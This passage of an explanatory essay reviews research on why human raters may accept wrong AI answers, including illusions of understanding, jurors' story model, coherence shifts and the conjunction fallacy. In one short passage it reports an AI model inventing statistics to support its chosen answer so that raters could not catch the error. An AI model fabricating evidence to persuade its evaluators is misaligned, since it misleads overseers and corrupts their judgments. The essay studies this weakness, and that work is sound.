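| After seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting the model's output | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made the crowd workers feel that they understood the model better. But when tested, the crowd workers correctly predicted an average of 2.66 of 8 outputs and the moderated group 2.85, compared with 1.86 for guessing. By the end, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the crowd workers had lowered their ratings of their own understanding.

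Writing an explanation lowered ratings significantly only in the moderated group. The crowd workers spent less time writing (an average of 6.7 minutes, against 10.9) and hardly changed their ratings until they saw their results. Raters usually work alone and quickly, so they may write an explanation without noticing that it is inadequate, and they seldom get their results straight afterwards. The crowd workers' steady ratings also suggest that rating the same thing repeatedly does not, by itself, lower ratings much.

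*Perceived System Predictability* (2026) found a similar mismatch with a system that judged whether sentences were positive or negative. When the researchers added noise to the system's estimates for individual words, participants became worse at predicting its judgments but felt just as able to predict them. The researchers suggest that participants' own views of whether each sentence was positive or negative created an illusion of understanding the system.

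Chatbots explain things in ordinary prose, which is closer to what raters see. *Overconfidence without Understanding* tested 102 university students on four questions. One group asked for explanations from a custom version of ChatGPT whose answers the researchers had controlled in advance. A second group received the same texts directly, and a third received nothing. The students predicted how well they could explain each answer, wrote their explanations, and then rated them. The gap between prediction and later rating was largest in the chatbot group.

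Two of the groups received identical texts, so the quality of the explanations can't account for the difference between them, and something about getting the text from a chatbot must have mattered. But the students who used the chatbot also wrote less accurate explanations than those who received the texts directly. The gap between their expected and actual performance may have been larger because they expected to do better, because they did worse, or both. Perhaps asking the questions distracted them from reading the answers.

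In *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 people solved ten problems in the style of the American law school admission test with an AI's help. Some saw only the AI's answer, some saw its full reasoning trace before the answer, and some saw a summary of the trace beside the answer. People who saw summaries did no better than those who saw only answers, although they trusted the AI more and enjoyed using it more. People who saw full traces did worse. All three groups substantially overestimated their performance, so people don't need to see any reasoning to become overconfident.

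Fernandes and colleagues then asked what connected the traces with overestimation. This kind of analysis estimates an indirect effect as

indirect effect = *a* × *b*

where *a* is the effect of the traces on something in between, such as enjoyment, and *b* is the association between that and overestimation among people who saw the same format. The indirect path ran through enjoyment and not through trust, which the researchers think is consistent with processing fluency. Because they assigned the formats at random, *a* can be read as a cause. They did not assign enjoyment at random, so *b* can't. People who thought they were doing well may have enjoyed themselves more for that reason.

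### From felt understanding to a false belief

This illusion does not by itself explain why people accept wrong answers. A person can overrate their understanding of a zipper without believing anything false about zippers, or be too sure they followed an explanation that happens to be correct. To explain why raters approve wrong answers, the illusion would have to change what they do. Most plausibly, raters who feel no gap in their understanding see no need to check, so they never find the error.

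Rozenblit and Keil similarly propose that the illusion ends the search for deeper explanations, in a passage quoted in Skeptophilia's *The illusion of understanding*. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) applies the idea to chatbots, arguing that users are less likely to look for outside verification when an issue already feels clear.

Researchers have tested parts of this route, but apparently not all of it. Jones and Haga's readers became more inclined both to believe in invented phenomena and to feel that they understood them. However, a report that scientists have explained something is also good evidence that it exists, so belief could have risen without felt understanding. The 2014 study by Rhodes, Rodriguez and Shah counts against the route, since irrelevant neuroscience increased people's sense of understanding without making the article more convincing.

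The reasoning traces that Palod and colleagues tested are also hard for this account to explain, because the traces made people accept more answers even though people didn't find them very helpful. But people were asked whether the reasoning helped them understand how the model had reached its answer. They might still have felt that they understood the problem itself.

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) asked people both how easy a piece of AI reasoning was to understand and whether they would verify it before using it. If people who found the reasoning easy were less inclined to verify it, that would be consistent with ease discouraging verification, but it would not show that ease was the cause. Also, people who say they would verify something often don't.

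Losing the illusion might not lead people to check, either. Meyers and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which people tried and failed to explain an economic issue, then learned what either economists or the public thought about it. They shifted their opinions more towards the economists' view than towards the public's. People who realize that they don't understand something may therefore defer to whoever seems to know. A rater who thinks of the AI as an expert could trust its answer more after noticing a gap in their own understanding.

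A direct test would change how well raters feel they understand the explanations without changing the explanations themselves, perhaps by asking questions about mechanisms first, as Zemla and Corral did. The experimenter would then record how often raters opened the source and how many right and wrong answers they approved. If the illusion works by discouraging checks, raters who feel they understand less should check more and approve fewer wrong answers, and most of that difference in approvals should disappear when they have no source to open.

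## How does a good story win a jury's belief?

People can feel that they understand something without changing what they believe, but jurors have to decide what happened and give a verdict. In the 1980s, the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed that jurors turn the evidence into a story and base their verdict on the story they find best. The Open University's *Jury decision making* calls this *story model* the most popular psychological theory of how juries decide. If the model is right, the same evidence can be more or less persuasive depending on how easily it forms a story.

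### From evidence to verdict

Evidence reaches a jury in a poor state for understanding. Witnesses describe fragments of events out of order, often nobody saw the crucial moment, and the rules of evidence may keep out information about motives. Pennington and Hastie (1993), in *A Theory of Explanation-Based Decision Making*, divide the juror's task into three stages:

1. The juror builds a causal story of what happened, using the testimony, knowledge of similar events, and expectations about what a story should contain, such as a triggering event, goals, actions and consequences.
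2. The juror learns the possible verdicts from the judge's instructions. Each verdict is a list of requirements about who did what, in what state of mind and in what circumstances.
3. The juror looks for the verdict that best matches the story. If the story has the defendant "pinned against a wall", for example, the juror must decide whether that counts as being "unable to escape", as self-defense might require. If the story doesn't meet all the requirements for a conviction beyond a reasonable doubt, the juror should acquit.

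The model's most distinctive claim is that jurors base their verdicts on the story rather than the original evidence. Two jurors who heard the same testimony and understood the law the same way could therefore reach different verdicts because they filled gaps in the testimony differently.

Stories can also lead jurors to misread the law. In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, Hastie and Pennington describe mock jurors who had to decide whether a defendant had tried to "exhaust all means to avoid combat". The jurors imagined how a person trying to do so would have acted, and often concluded that such a person would never have been at the scene of the fight. Misreading the instruction in this way, they denied the defendant a claim of self-defense.

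### What makes a story acceptable?

In *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, Hastie and Pennington (1996) set out the principles by which jurors accept a story. *Coverage* is how much of the evidence the story accounts for. *Coherence* has three parts. A story is *consistent* if it doesn't contradict itself or evidence the juror believes. It is *plausible* if it fits what the juror knows about how things usually happen, and *complete* if it has all the parts the juror expects, including motives that link one event to the next.

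Coverage and coherence determine which story a juror accepts and affect the juror's confidence in it. That confidence also depends on *uniqueness*, because a juror who can see two coherent stories has less reason to be sure of either. Confidence in the verdict depends on *goodness of fit* as well, which is how closely the accepted story matches the requirements for that verdict.

The 1995 murder trial of the former football star O.J. Simpson shows how these principles can work against each other. The prosecution told a single chronological story in which Simpson killed his ex-wife and her friend out of jealousy and anger and left a trail of blood. One of the defense's stories covered much of the same blood evidence by claiming that a racist detective had planted it. Hastie and Pennington suggest that Black jurors found this story more plausible than white jurors did because they knew of more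 cases of police misconduct. They wrote after the acquittal, with little information about the jurors, and call their analysis speculative.

### Interviews and a memory test

In *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making* (1986), Pennington and Hastie showed a filmed murder trial to people from jury pools, asked each for a verdict, and interviewed them at length. The defendant, Johnson, had stabbed a man called Caldwell after a quarrel at a bar. People who reached different verdicts told different stories about the killing, but they did not differ systematically in how they understood the possible verdicts or applied the standard of proof.

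In the stories jurors told to explain their verdicts, 45% of the events were absent from the testimony, according to the Geophysical Institute's *Psychology in the Jury Room*. The jurors had paid attention, since together they recalled 93% of the facts. The testimony did not establish, for example, whether Johnson had been carrying the knife all evening or had gone home to get it. Upper-middle-class jurors tended to assume that he had gone home, which suggested a planned murder. Working-class jurors more readily accepted that a man might routinely carry a knife.

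These interviews can't show that the stories caused the verdicts. The jurors explained their verdicts after reaching them, and the questions may have prompted them to form stories they otherwise wouldn't have.

Pennington and Hastie's next study, published in 1988, avoided the second problem by not asking for a story. As OnFiction's *Juries and Stories* (2011) describes it, participants read 119 statements from the same trial, gave a verdict, and then took a surprise memory test. Those who chose a given verdict recognized more statements from the matching story than those who chose the opposite verdict, and more often "recognized" statements that the story implied but that they had never read. People evidently form stories without prompting, but the participants might still have chosen a verdict first and reinterpreted the evidence to suit it.

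### The same evidence in two orders

To test whether stories cause verdicts, Pennington and Hastie varied how easily people could build a story from the evidence. They first reported the experiment in *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (1987). They played 130 college students a recorded summary of the Johnson trial, with 50 sentences of prosecution evidence followed by 50 of defense evidence. Each side's evidence came either in *story order*, the sequence in which the events had happened, or in *witness order*, the sequence in which witnesses had presented it at the original trial. The students then chose between murder and not guilty.

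| Students who chose "guilty" | Defense in story order | Defense in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

The conviction rate was 47 percentage points higher when only the prosecution's evidence was in story order than when only the defense's was. If the four groups were about equal in size, the standard error of that difference is 11 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The true effect could plausibly be from about 26 to 68 points. Story order helped each side by a similar amount. When both sides used it, the conviction rate was about the same as when neither did.

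Every student heard the same sentences, so the evidence against Johnson was equally strong in all four groups. The students' verdicts also can't have determined the order of the evidence, so the experiment avoids the main weakness of the interviews and the memory test. It is therefore good evidence that a case can become more persuasive without better logic or evidence.

It is less clear that story order works specifically by helping people build a story. Chronological evidence is also easier to follow, so processing fluency might explain part of the effect. Witness order keeps each witness's statements together, which could make it easier to judge each witness separately. The experiment also didn't test whether a more coherent story beats a less coherent one, because with enough effort, students could have assembled the same story from either order.

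The results for confidence are harder to fit into the model. Whichever verdict they chose, students were most confident when both sides' evidence came in story order. Pennington and Hastie had not predicted this, but took it as further support for the importance of the alternative story. But if uniqueness increases confidence, students should have been most confident when only one side had an easy story. Perhaps they were more confident because the whole trial was easier to understand. The ratings of each side's strength fit the model better, since they depended partly on how the other side had presented its evidence.

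### Stories or running totals?

The main rivals to the story model assume that jurors keep a running total of how likely guilt is, and update it as they hear each piece of evidence. In a Bayesian model, the update is

new odds of guilt = old odds × likelihood ratio

where the *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if the defendant is innocent. Suppose a juror starts with odds of 1 to 4, then hears one item that is three times as probable under guilt and another that is half as probable. The odds end at 3 to 8, whichever item comes first.

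Other models have jurors move part of the way from their current belief towards the value of each new item:

new belief = old belief + *w* × (value of the evidence − old belief)

With this formula, order does matter. If a juror starts at 50%, *w* is 0.3, and the two items are worth 90% and 20%, the juror ends at about 49% when the 20% item comes last and 56% when the 90% item does. But evidence in chronological order gets no special advantage.

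Pennington and Hastie compared these models with their own in *Explaining the Evidence* (1992), which reports three experiments. The first again changed how easily people could build stories. This affected their verdicts and how much they were influenced by evidence about credibility, but not how well they remembered the evidence. So story order doesn't seem to work just by making evidence easier to remember.

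In the other two experiments, the story model best described how people reached a judgment when the researchers asked for a single one at the end of the case. When the researchers asked for a judgment after each block of evidence, people behaved as the second formula predicts. The story model may therefore describe how people reason when they judge a large body of evidence all at once, as jurors do, and not how they always reason.

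In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, Qiao and Lagnado (2025) found a similar split. They gave 159 people four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defense evidence, and varied which side came last. Among people who gave a judgment after every piece, the average estimate of the probability of guilt was 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defense did. Among people who judged each side's evidence as a whole, the order made no detectable difference. The study varied the order of the two sides but kept the order within each side fixed, so it doesn't replicate the story-order experiment.

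The researchers also asked participants how probable the evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if the defendant were innocent, and used the answers to calculate what a Bayesian would conclude. People who judged one piece of evidence at a time came close to the Bayesian result. Those who judged the evidence as a whole, and heard the defense last, put the probability of guilt at 50% when their own answers implied 63%. These participants may have left out evidence that didn't fit their story, as Pennington and Hastie's theory allows. But people also find it hard to estimate how probable four pieces of evidence are together, so the estimates used to calculate the 63% may have been poor.

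A rater who reads a whole AI explanation before giving one verdict is much like the people who judged at the end. Asking for a judgment after each step might lead the rater to weigh the steps separately, but it could also give the last step too much influence.

### How far do the findings reach?

Researchers mostly study mock jurors because they can't observe real ones. According to *Jury Decision Making*, a review of the research, the taping of several federal juries in 1955 caused such protest that the federal government and most states banned access to jury rooms. In the story-order experiment, students judged a single case from a short recording, without deliberating. In their advice to judges, Hastie and Pennington say that nearly all of their mock jurors reasoned through stories, but that their research did not cover extremely violent or racially charged cases.

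Lawyers can also supply a story before the evidence begins. *The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments* (Hastie, 1999) mentions an unpublished experiment in which 75% of mock jurors convicted after an opening statement that told the prosecution's story, compared with 40% after one that told the defense's. Real jurors usually hear opening statements from both sides, which may partly make up for the difficulty of following a story when the evidence comes witness by witness.

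Hastie's figures suggest that a weak defense story didn't help the defense. Conviction rates were 48–54% with a weak story and 42–45% without one. Hastie also says that a weak story is worse than none, but the figures support this only loosely because the difference was not statistically reliable.

The model has some support outside criminal trials. For *What's the story?* (2008), Hastie asked 20 students to think aloud while deciding whether a company should pay punitive damages. Fifteen relied mainly on a narrative, often one with corporate greed as the motive. Only one student fully considered every legal requirement in the judge's instructions. The study is small, but it suggests that jurors can reach a confident verdict from a story while neglecting questions the law requires them to answer.

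### Is a good story evidence?

Jurors can be rational in preferring the better story. A true account can't contradict other truths, and it should explain why the evidence looks as it does, so coverage and consistency partly measure how good an explanation is. *Narrative, Truth, and Trial* (2013) describes Michael Pardo and Ronald Allen's theory that fact-finders at trial should compare how plausible the two sides' explanations are. On this view, jurors who compare whole stories are doing their job, and don't need to put a probability on each element of the case.

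A Bayesian could accept much of this. If a story explains ten independent pieces of evidence that would be surprising if the story were false, the likelihood ratio is high. But completeness is a less reliable guide to the truth, because an invented motive can fill a gap in a story as well as a proven one, and each added motive is another claim that might be false. Plausibility depends on what the juror already believes, as the assumptions about Johnson's knife showed.

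Hastie and Pennington think jurors give too little weight to the credibility of sources and to the strength of the inferences that connect evidence to a conclusion. The Dutch researchers Willem Wagenaar, Peter van Koppen and Hans Crombag addressed this problem in the 1990s with their theory of *anchored narratives*. They argued that a conviction requires both a good story and evidence that anchors the story's important parts in general rules people accept, such as the rule that witnesses usually tell the truth under oath. Since such rules have exceptions, a court must ask whether a particular witness might be one.

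Much of the evidence at a trial comes from people who did not write the story, so a false story will probably fail to explain some of it. An AI model can write both the story and the evidence for it. The model that chose the open-access answer also made up the statistics in it, so a rater who didn't check those statistics against the passage had no independent facts that could contradict them.

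## How does settling on an answer change the way the evidence looks?

People who fit evidence into a story may also come to see the evidence differently. *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning* (Simon and Read, 2023) describes an old experiment by Esch. Participants read about Bob, who thinks Jim is stupid and a bore. Bob reads some poems, likes them so much that he tracks down the author, and finds that Jim wrote them. Asked how Bob would react, 46% expected him to think better of Jim, and 29% expected him to think worse of the poems. Most of the others resolved the conflict another way, such as by having Bob doubt that Jim was the author.

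Bob's opinion of the poems was evidence about Jim, so it is odd that his opinion of Jim would change his opinion of the poems. Simon and Read explain such reactions by *coherence-based reasoning*, the theory that people look for the set of beliefs that fit together best. Evidence makes a conclusion more or less believable, and the emerging conclusion also changes how believable the evidence seems.

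### Beliefs as a network

The philosopher Paul Thagard wrote a program called ECHO that turns this idea into arithmetic. Thagard (1997), in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, describes how it works:

1. Each proposition becomes a node. Its *activation* runs from −1 (rejected) to 1 (accepted) and usually starts at 0.
2. A positive link joins propositions that support each other, such as a hypothesis and a fact it explains. A negative link joins propositions that conflict.
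3. Each observation also has a positive link to a special node fixed at 1. This gives observations some support of their own, though the program can still reject them.
4. The program updates all the nodes at once, and repeats this until they stop changing.

Links work equally in both directions. Rival explanations of the same fact normally get a negative link even if both could be true. For example, a meteorite and a fall in sea level could both have helped kill the dinosaurs, but Thagard notes that scientists generally treat them as competitors.

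To update node *j*, the program first adds up what reaches it from its neighbors:

net_j = Σ w_ij · a_i(t)

Here *w* is the weight of a link and *a* is an activation. The new activation is then

a_j(t+1) = (1 − d) · a_j(t) + net_j · (1 − a_j(t)), if net_j is positive

a_j(t+1) = (1 − d) · a_j(t) + net_j · (a_j(t) + 1), otherwise

The decay *d* pulls every node back towards 0, so a belief that nothing supports or opposes fades to neutral. The last factor in each line shrinks as a node nears its limit, which keeps activations between −1 and 1. Thagard's default values are 0.04 for positive links, −0.06 for negative links and 0.05 for decay.

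### A delayed flight

Suppose, to invent a case, that someone wants to know whether fog or a mechanical fault delayed a flight. There are three pieces of evidence:

- The weather record shows fog. This supports the fog explanation, and has a link of 0.3 to the special node because such records are reliable.
- A passenger says that an engineer came aboard. This supports the fault explanation, but its link to the special node is only 0.1.
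- The captain blamed "conditions", which could mean the weather or the condition of the plane. The node stands for the claim that the captain meant the weather. It has a positive link to fog, a negative link to a fault, and no link to the special node.

Fog and a fault are also joined by a negative link. The positive links among these five nodes are set to 0.2 and the negative ones to −0.3. These values are larger than Thagard's so that the changes show up sooner. Decay is 0.05.

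In the first step, only the activations of the two observations change, to 0.3 and 0.1. In the second, fog rises to 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, a fault to 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and the weather record to 0.495. In the third, fog's net input is 0.2 × 0.495 − 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.093, so its new activation is 0.95 × 0.06 + 0.093 × 0.94, or about 0.14. The activation of the captain's remark changes for the first time in this step, by 0.2 × 0.06 − 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006.

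| Activation | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 5 | Step 10 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog caused the delay | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| A fault caused the delay | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | −0.45 | −0.93 |
| Weather record is right | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Passenger is right | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.49 | −0.63 |
| Captain meant the weather | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.90 |

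The captain's remark goes from neutral to nearly certain, although we have learned nothing new about the captain. The passenger becomes more credible at first, then not credible at all as the fault explanation loses support. The fog explanation, which was only slightly ahead early on, is now almost completely accepted.

Simon and Read give a formula for how well such a network fits together:

coherence = sum of w_ij · a_i · a_j over all linked pairs

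A pair of propositions adds to coherence when they support each other and are both accepted or both rejected, or when they conflict and only one is accepted. Rejecting an observation raises the network's coherence from 0.23 at step 3 to 1.17 at the end. The only link that still counts against the final state is the passenger's direct support.

Without the captain's remark, the fog explanation would have reached 0.66 instead of 0.76 by step 10, and finished at 0.90 instead of 0.93. The remark favored neither explanation at first, but the fog explanation gave it a meaning that then supported that explanation.

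### Quest against Smith

Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, looked for the same pattern in people. They wrote a legal case in which a software company, Quest, sued an investor called Smith for libel. Smith had posted a gloomy message about Quest on an electronic bulletin board, and the company had gone bankrupt soon afterwards. The two sides disagreed on six points:

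- whether the message was well founded
- whether it had caused the collapse
- whether Smith had acted out of spite
- whether he had broken a company rule
- whether the law should regulate speech on the Internet
- whether the Internet was more like a newspaper, which libel law covered, or a telephone system, which it did not

Before they heard of Quest, students rated how much they agreed with similar claims in separate short scenarios. They then read the case, gave a verdict and rated the claims again. In the first experiment, Holyoak and Simon analyzed ratings from 48 students, of whom 26 decided for Quest and 22 for Smith. In the third, they randomly assigned 64 students to read that Smith's past dealings with companies had been either honest or unscrupulous.

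| Average rating from −5 to 5 (higher favors Quest) | Before the case | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, decided for Quest | 0.37 | 1.42 |
| Experiment 1, decided for Smith | −0.20 | −1.56 |
| Experiment 3, unscrupulous Smith | −0.27 | 0.93 |
| Experiment 3, honest Smith | 0.01 | −0.71 |

In the first experiment, the gap between the two camps grew from about 0.6 points to 3.0. Holyoak and Simon call such changes *coherence shifts*. All six points moved towards the verdict, and the number of significantly positive correlations among the points and the eventual verdict rose from 2 to 20, out of 21. At first, students thought the Internet was somewhat like both a newspaper and a telephone system, and the two ratings had a weak positive correlation (0.28). By the end, students who accepted one comparison tended to reject the other (−0.65).

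Although the class had split almost evenly, 75% of the students rated their confidence in the verdict at one of the top two levels on a five-point scale. Of their earlier ratings, only support for regulating the Internet by law predicted the verdict. Holyoak and Simon suggest that this opinion may have been the starting point for some students' verdicts, much as the reliable weather record was for fog. In their simulation, one slightly stronger initial opinion was enough to decide the whole case.

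### Did the ratings move before the verdict?

People who have just given a verdict might change their ratings of the claims to justify it. To test this, Holyoak and Simon told some students to hold off deciding because another judge's ruling, highly relevant to the case, was on its way. The students rated the claims while they waited, then learned that the ruling wouldn't come, gave their verdict and rated the claims again. Their ratings had already shifted before the verdict and changed little after it.

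Holyoak and Simon conclude that growing coherence helps people reach a decision and doesn't just help them defend one. The timing is less clear than this suggests, because students had to say which side they leaned towards just before the middle test. Six of the 30 later switched sides, so a leaning was not always a firm decision, but it could still have influenced the ratings. The main analysis also left out those six, whose ratings were the most likely to change between the middle and last tests.

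The first experiment also can't show whether the verdicts influenced the ratings or the ratings influenced the verdicts. Someone who becomes convinced that the message was unfounded has good reason to decide for Quest, and any theory of judgment predicts that. The third experiment is better evidence, because the students were randomly assigned to read different descriptions of Smith. Of those who read that he was unscrupulous, 78% decided for Quest, compared with 28% of the others. The two groups' ratings also differed on points other than his motive.

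But a history of libeling companies is a sensible reason to doubt that Smith's latest message was well founded. It has no bearing on whether the Internet resembles a newspaper or whether the law should regulate speech, and the differences on those two points went in the predicted direction but were not statistically significant (p = .12 and p = .28). The differences were significant for whether the message was true, whether it caused the collapse and whether Smith broke the rule, where his reputation could have mattered more directly.

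Holyoak and Simon tested this alternative by fitting statistical models to the data. In one model, Smith's character affected only the view of his motive, which affected the verdict, and the verdict affected everything else. This model fitted better than models in which his character directly affected several arguments. With 64 people, such comparisons are suggestive at best.

The same students then judged an unrelated dispute over how large a bonus an Internet company owed its employees. One side compared the company to a newspaper and the other to a telephone company. Students who had come to favor the newspaper comparison in the Quest case tended to favor it again (a correlation of 0.45). Smith's character also slightly affected whether students credited the company's profits to its employees or to its new computers (p < .05), even though it was irrelevant to that question. Smith's character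 had no significant effect on their verdict in the bonus dispute.

People may not notice that their views have moved. Holyoak and Simon asked students to recall the original ratings they had given about half an hour earlier. Smith's supporters recalled an average of −0.81, when it had been −0.34, and Quest's supporters recalled 0.16 instead of −0.10. Raters may therefore not be able to tell reliably whether an explanation changed their minds.

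### Murder and marriage

Read, Snow and Simon (2003), in *Constraint Satisfaction Processes in Social Reasoning*, used the same method with larger groups. They asked 334 people to judge a murder case, and separately asked 183 people whether to buy an engagement gift for a couple who might not stay together. In both studies, people's ratings of the facts shifted towards their decision. From the reported statistics, the verdict accounts for about 38% of the variation in how people's ratings of the murder evidence changed. The equivalent figure for the gift decision is about 10%.

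The researchers also asked about general beliefs, such as whether people are usually accurate at identifying someone they have seen once or twice before. In the murder case, participants who convicted became more inclined to accept general beliefs that favored guilt, and those who acquitted became less inclined to accept them. The verdict accounts for about 15% of the variation in these changes. One fictional defendant's guilt should hardly affect how good people in general are at identifying faces. General beliefs did not shift in the study of the couple, so this may happen only in some kinds of case.

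In the study of the couple, telling people that the task measured their social intelligence did not change the size of the shift. If this instruction made people think harder, as intended, then thinking harder did not reduce the shift.

In *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* (2004), Simon, Snow and Read gave people a complicated legal case and varied the strength of the evidence and the standard of proof. This changed how many people chose each verdict, but the pattern of shifts in their ratings of the evidence stayed the same. When people changed their preferred verdict, their view of the facts changed to match. Simon and Read add that people whose ratings shift more also tend to be more confident. The theory predicts this because a lopsided view of the evidence leaves little reason for doubt.

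### Hearing only one side

If confidence depends on how well the evidence fits together, people should be more confident when they hear only one side. *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, 1996) tested this with 137 students and six short legal cases. Some students read both sides' arguments. The others read either the background facts alone or the background with one side's arguments, and knew they would get nothing more. The arguments added no facts to the background.

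All the students guessed how many of 20 jurors, who had read both sides, had voted for the plaintiff. They also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number, so a narrower range meant more confidence.

| Average | Background only | Plaintiff's side | Defendant's side | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess (votes for plaintiff) | 10.3 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 11.3 |
| Width of range | 10.8 | 10.5 | 10.3 | 11.1 |
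| Error (votes) | 4.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Students who read only one side leaned towards it, by a combined 2.8 votes across the two one-sided groups. They were also slightly more confident than students who read both sides, when they should have been less confident. Those who read only the plaintiff's side were also less accurate. The lean was largest when both sides had strong and equally persuasive arguments, which is when a missing side matters most.

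The effect on confidence is small, less than one vote in a range of about ten, and may partly reflect the order of the cases. The students with partial information always began with two background-only cases, and their ranges narrowed as they went on, while the ranges of students who read both sides widened. The lean is much clearer and appeared in all six cases.

Brenner and colleagues greatly reduced people's bias toward the side they had been shown by asking them to judge how strong the other side was. People could apparently allow for missing arguments but did not do so unprompted. Wen and colleagues' raters similarly saw an argument only for the answer the model had chosen.

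### Explaining makes it seem true

People can become more confident in a claim without hearing anyone else argue for it. In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), Derek Koehler reviewed studies in which people became more confident that something was true after researchers asked them to explain why it might be true or to imagine it happening.

Koehler proposes that people temporarily assume the claim is true and then check how plausibly it accounts for what they know. On this view, any task that makes people treat a claim as true should raise their confidence in it, even if they don't explain it.

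In the flight example, this would be like holding the fog explanation at a high activation for a while. The person would come to read the captain's remark as being about the weather and to see the passenger as unreliable. By the time they stopped assuming fog, their reading of the evidence would already have shifted in its favor. Someone asked to explain a mechanical fault could end up reading the same remark the opposite way.

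These studies are about explanations that people produce or imagine themselves. Tešić and Hahn, summarizing later research, say more broadly that providing an explanation for an event raises confidence in it. Reading someone else's explanation could work the same way, since a reader has to suppose, at least briefly, that the answer is right to see whether the explanation leads to it. To resist the effect, a reader would have to do the same for the rival answer.

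### Is it a mistake?

Simon and Read count it as a bias when a conclusion changes how someone evaluates the evidence for it, but they stress that the process behind it is useful. Readers of a smudged word may be unable to tell whether the first and last letters are B or D, or whether the middle one is E or F. But they see "bed" at once, because it is the only familiar word that fits, and then have no doubt about the letters. This is good reasoning, because knowing which words exist is evidence about the letters.

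The flight example shows how far good reasoning can go. Suppose fog and a fault are equally likely at the start, and the weather record is three times as probable if fog was the cause. The odds of fog become 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. The captain's word "conditions" is equally probable either way, so it should not change the odds. If the captain would have blamed whichever cause was real, there is also a 75% chance that "conditions" meant the weather.

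It is a mistake to use that conclusion as a second piece of evidence for fog. Someone who now gives the remark a likelihood ratio of 3 will reach odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%. But the weather record was the only reason to think the captain meant the weather, so this calculation counts the record twice.

Methods for calculating probabilities in networks have to prevent support from travelling round a loop and returning to where it started. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's basic method works only if there is no more than one path between any two nodes, so loops need special treatment. ECHO can run on networks with loops, but it doesn't calculate probabilities, and it doesn't stop support from returning to its starting point. Thagard defends the program as a less demanding approximation. His largest example, the dispute between Copernicus and Ptolemy, has 143 propositions, and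 he found that a version for Pearl's method would need 45,348 conditional probabilities. No person could supply them all, so people probably have to approximate too.

Most of the results above don't show double counting by themselves. A juror who decides that Smith was spiteful may reasonably read his message less charitably, and makes a mistake only if they then treat that reading as a further reason to think him spiteful. Brenner and colleagues' students failed to allow for evidence they hadn't seen, which is a different error. In the Quest case, students who kept to the same side became more confident between the middle test and the verdict (from 3.4 to 3.9 out of 5) without learning anything new about the dispute. But they had been expecting another judge's ruling, so it made sense to be less sure while they waited.

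The best evidence of double counting is that people become more confident in a claim after explaining it. A researcher's request to explain something is no reason to think it true, so any added confidence must come from what people already knew. Some of the increase may be legitimate, because the task can remind them of facts they had overlooked. But if they look for such facts on only one side, they still give that side more weight than it deserves. The link between larger shifts and greater confidence also points to double counting, though it is only a correlation. So does the effect of Smith's character on who deserved credit for another company's profits, though that effect was small and was found in a single experiment.

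If mutual support only strengthens the answer a rater already favors, it will make raters more confident without changing which answers they approve. It can do more harm when raters read the explanation before forming a view, because the explanation may then determine which answer they favor. After that, a quotation that would have looked doubtful on its own may look like confirmation.

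## Why does added detail make a claim seem likelier?

Every detail in a story is one more thing that could be false, yet people often judge the more detailed version of a claim to be more probable. Under the *conjunction rule*, it can't be:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A), and P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Whenever A and B are both true, B is true, so "A and B" can't be more probable than B. This holds whether or not A and B are related. People commit the *conjunction fallacy* when they judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone.

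### Linda the bank teller

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a fictional woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. People then judged the probability of statements about her, including that she is a bank teller and that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement.

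Tversky and Kahneman described a woman named Linda and asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman tried increasingly plain versions of the question to get people to notice this.

| Version of the question | People who broke the rule |
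|---|---|
| Rank eight statements (no training in statistics) | 89% |
| Rank eight statements (doctoral students in decision science) | 85% |
| Choose the more probable of the two statements | 85% |
| Rate each from 1 to 9 | 82% |
| The same, but "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 57% |
| Choose one to bet on for an imagined $10 | 56% |
| Rate each from 1 to 9 (graduate students with several statistics courses) | 36% |

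Nearly everyone obeyed the rule when the researchers described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman. So added detail makes a claim seem likelier only when it fits something people already have in mind.

Tversky and Kahneman attributed the effect to *representativeness*, the tendency to judge how probable something is by how well it matches a mental model. Linda doesn't resemble a typical bank teller, but she seems more like a feminist bank teller. When other students ranked the statements by how much Linda resembled each type of person, their average ranks correlated almost perfectly (0.98) with the ranks for probability.

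Physicians made this mistake even about medicine. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 of them about cases such as a woman with a blood clot in the lung, which often causes shortness of breath and very rarely causes partial paralysis. On average, 91% ranked a likely and an unlikely symptom together as likelier than the unlikely one alone. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) suggests that people could make a similar mistake with the rules that machine-learning programs produce, preferring a rule that fits their picture of a category to one that classifies cases more accurately.

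### Adding a cause or a motive

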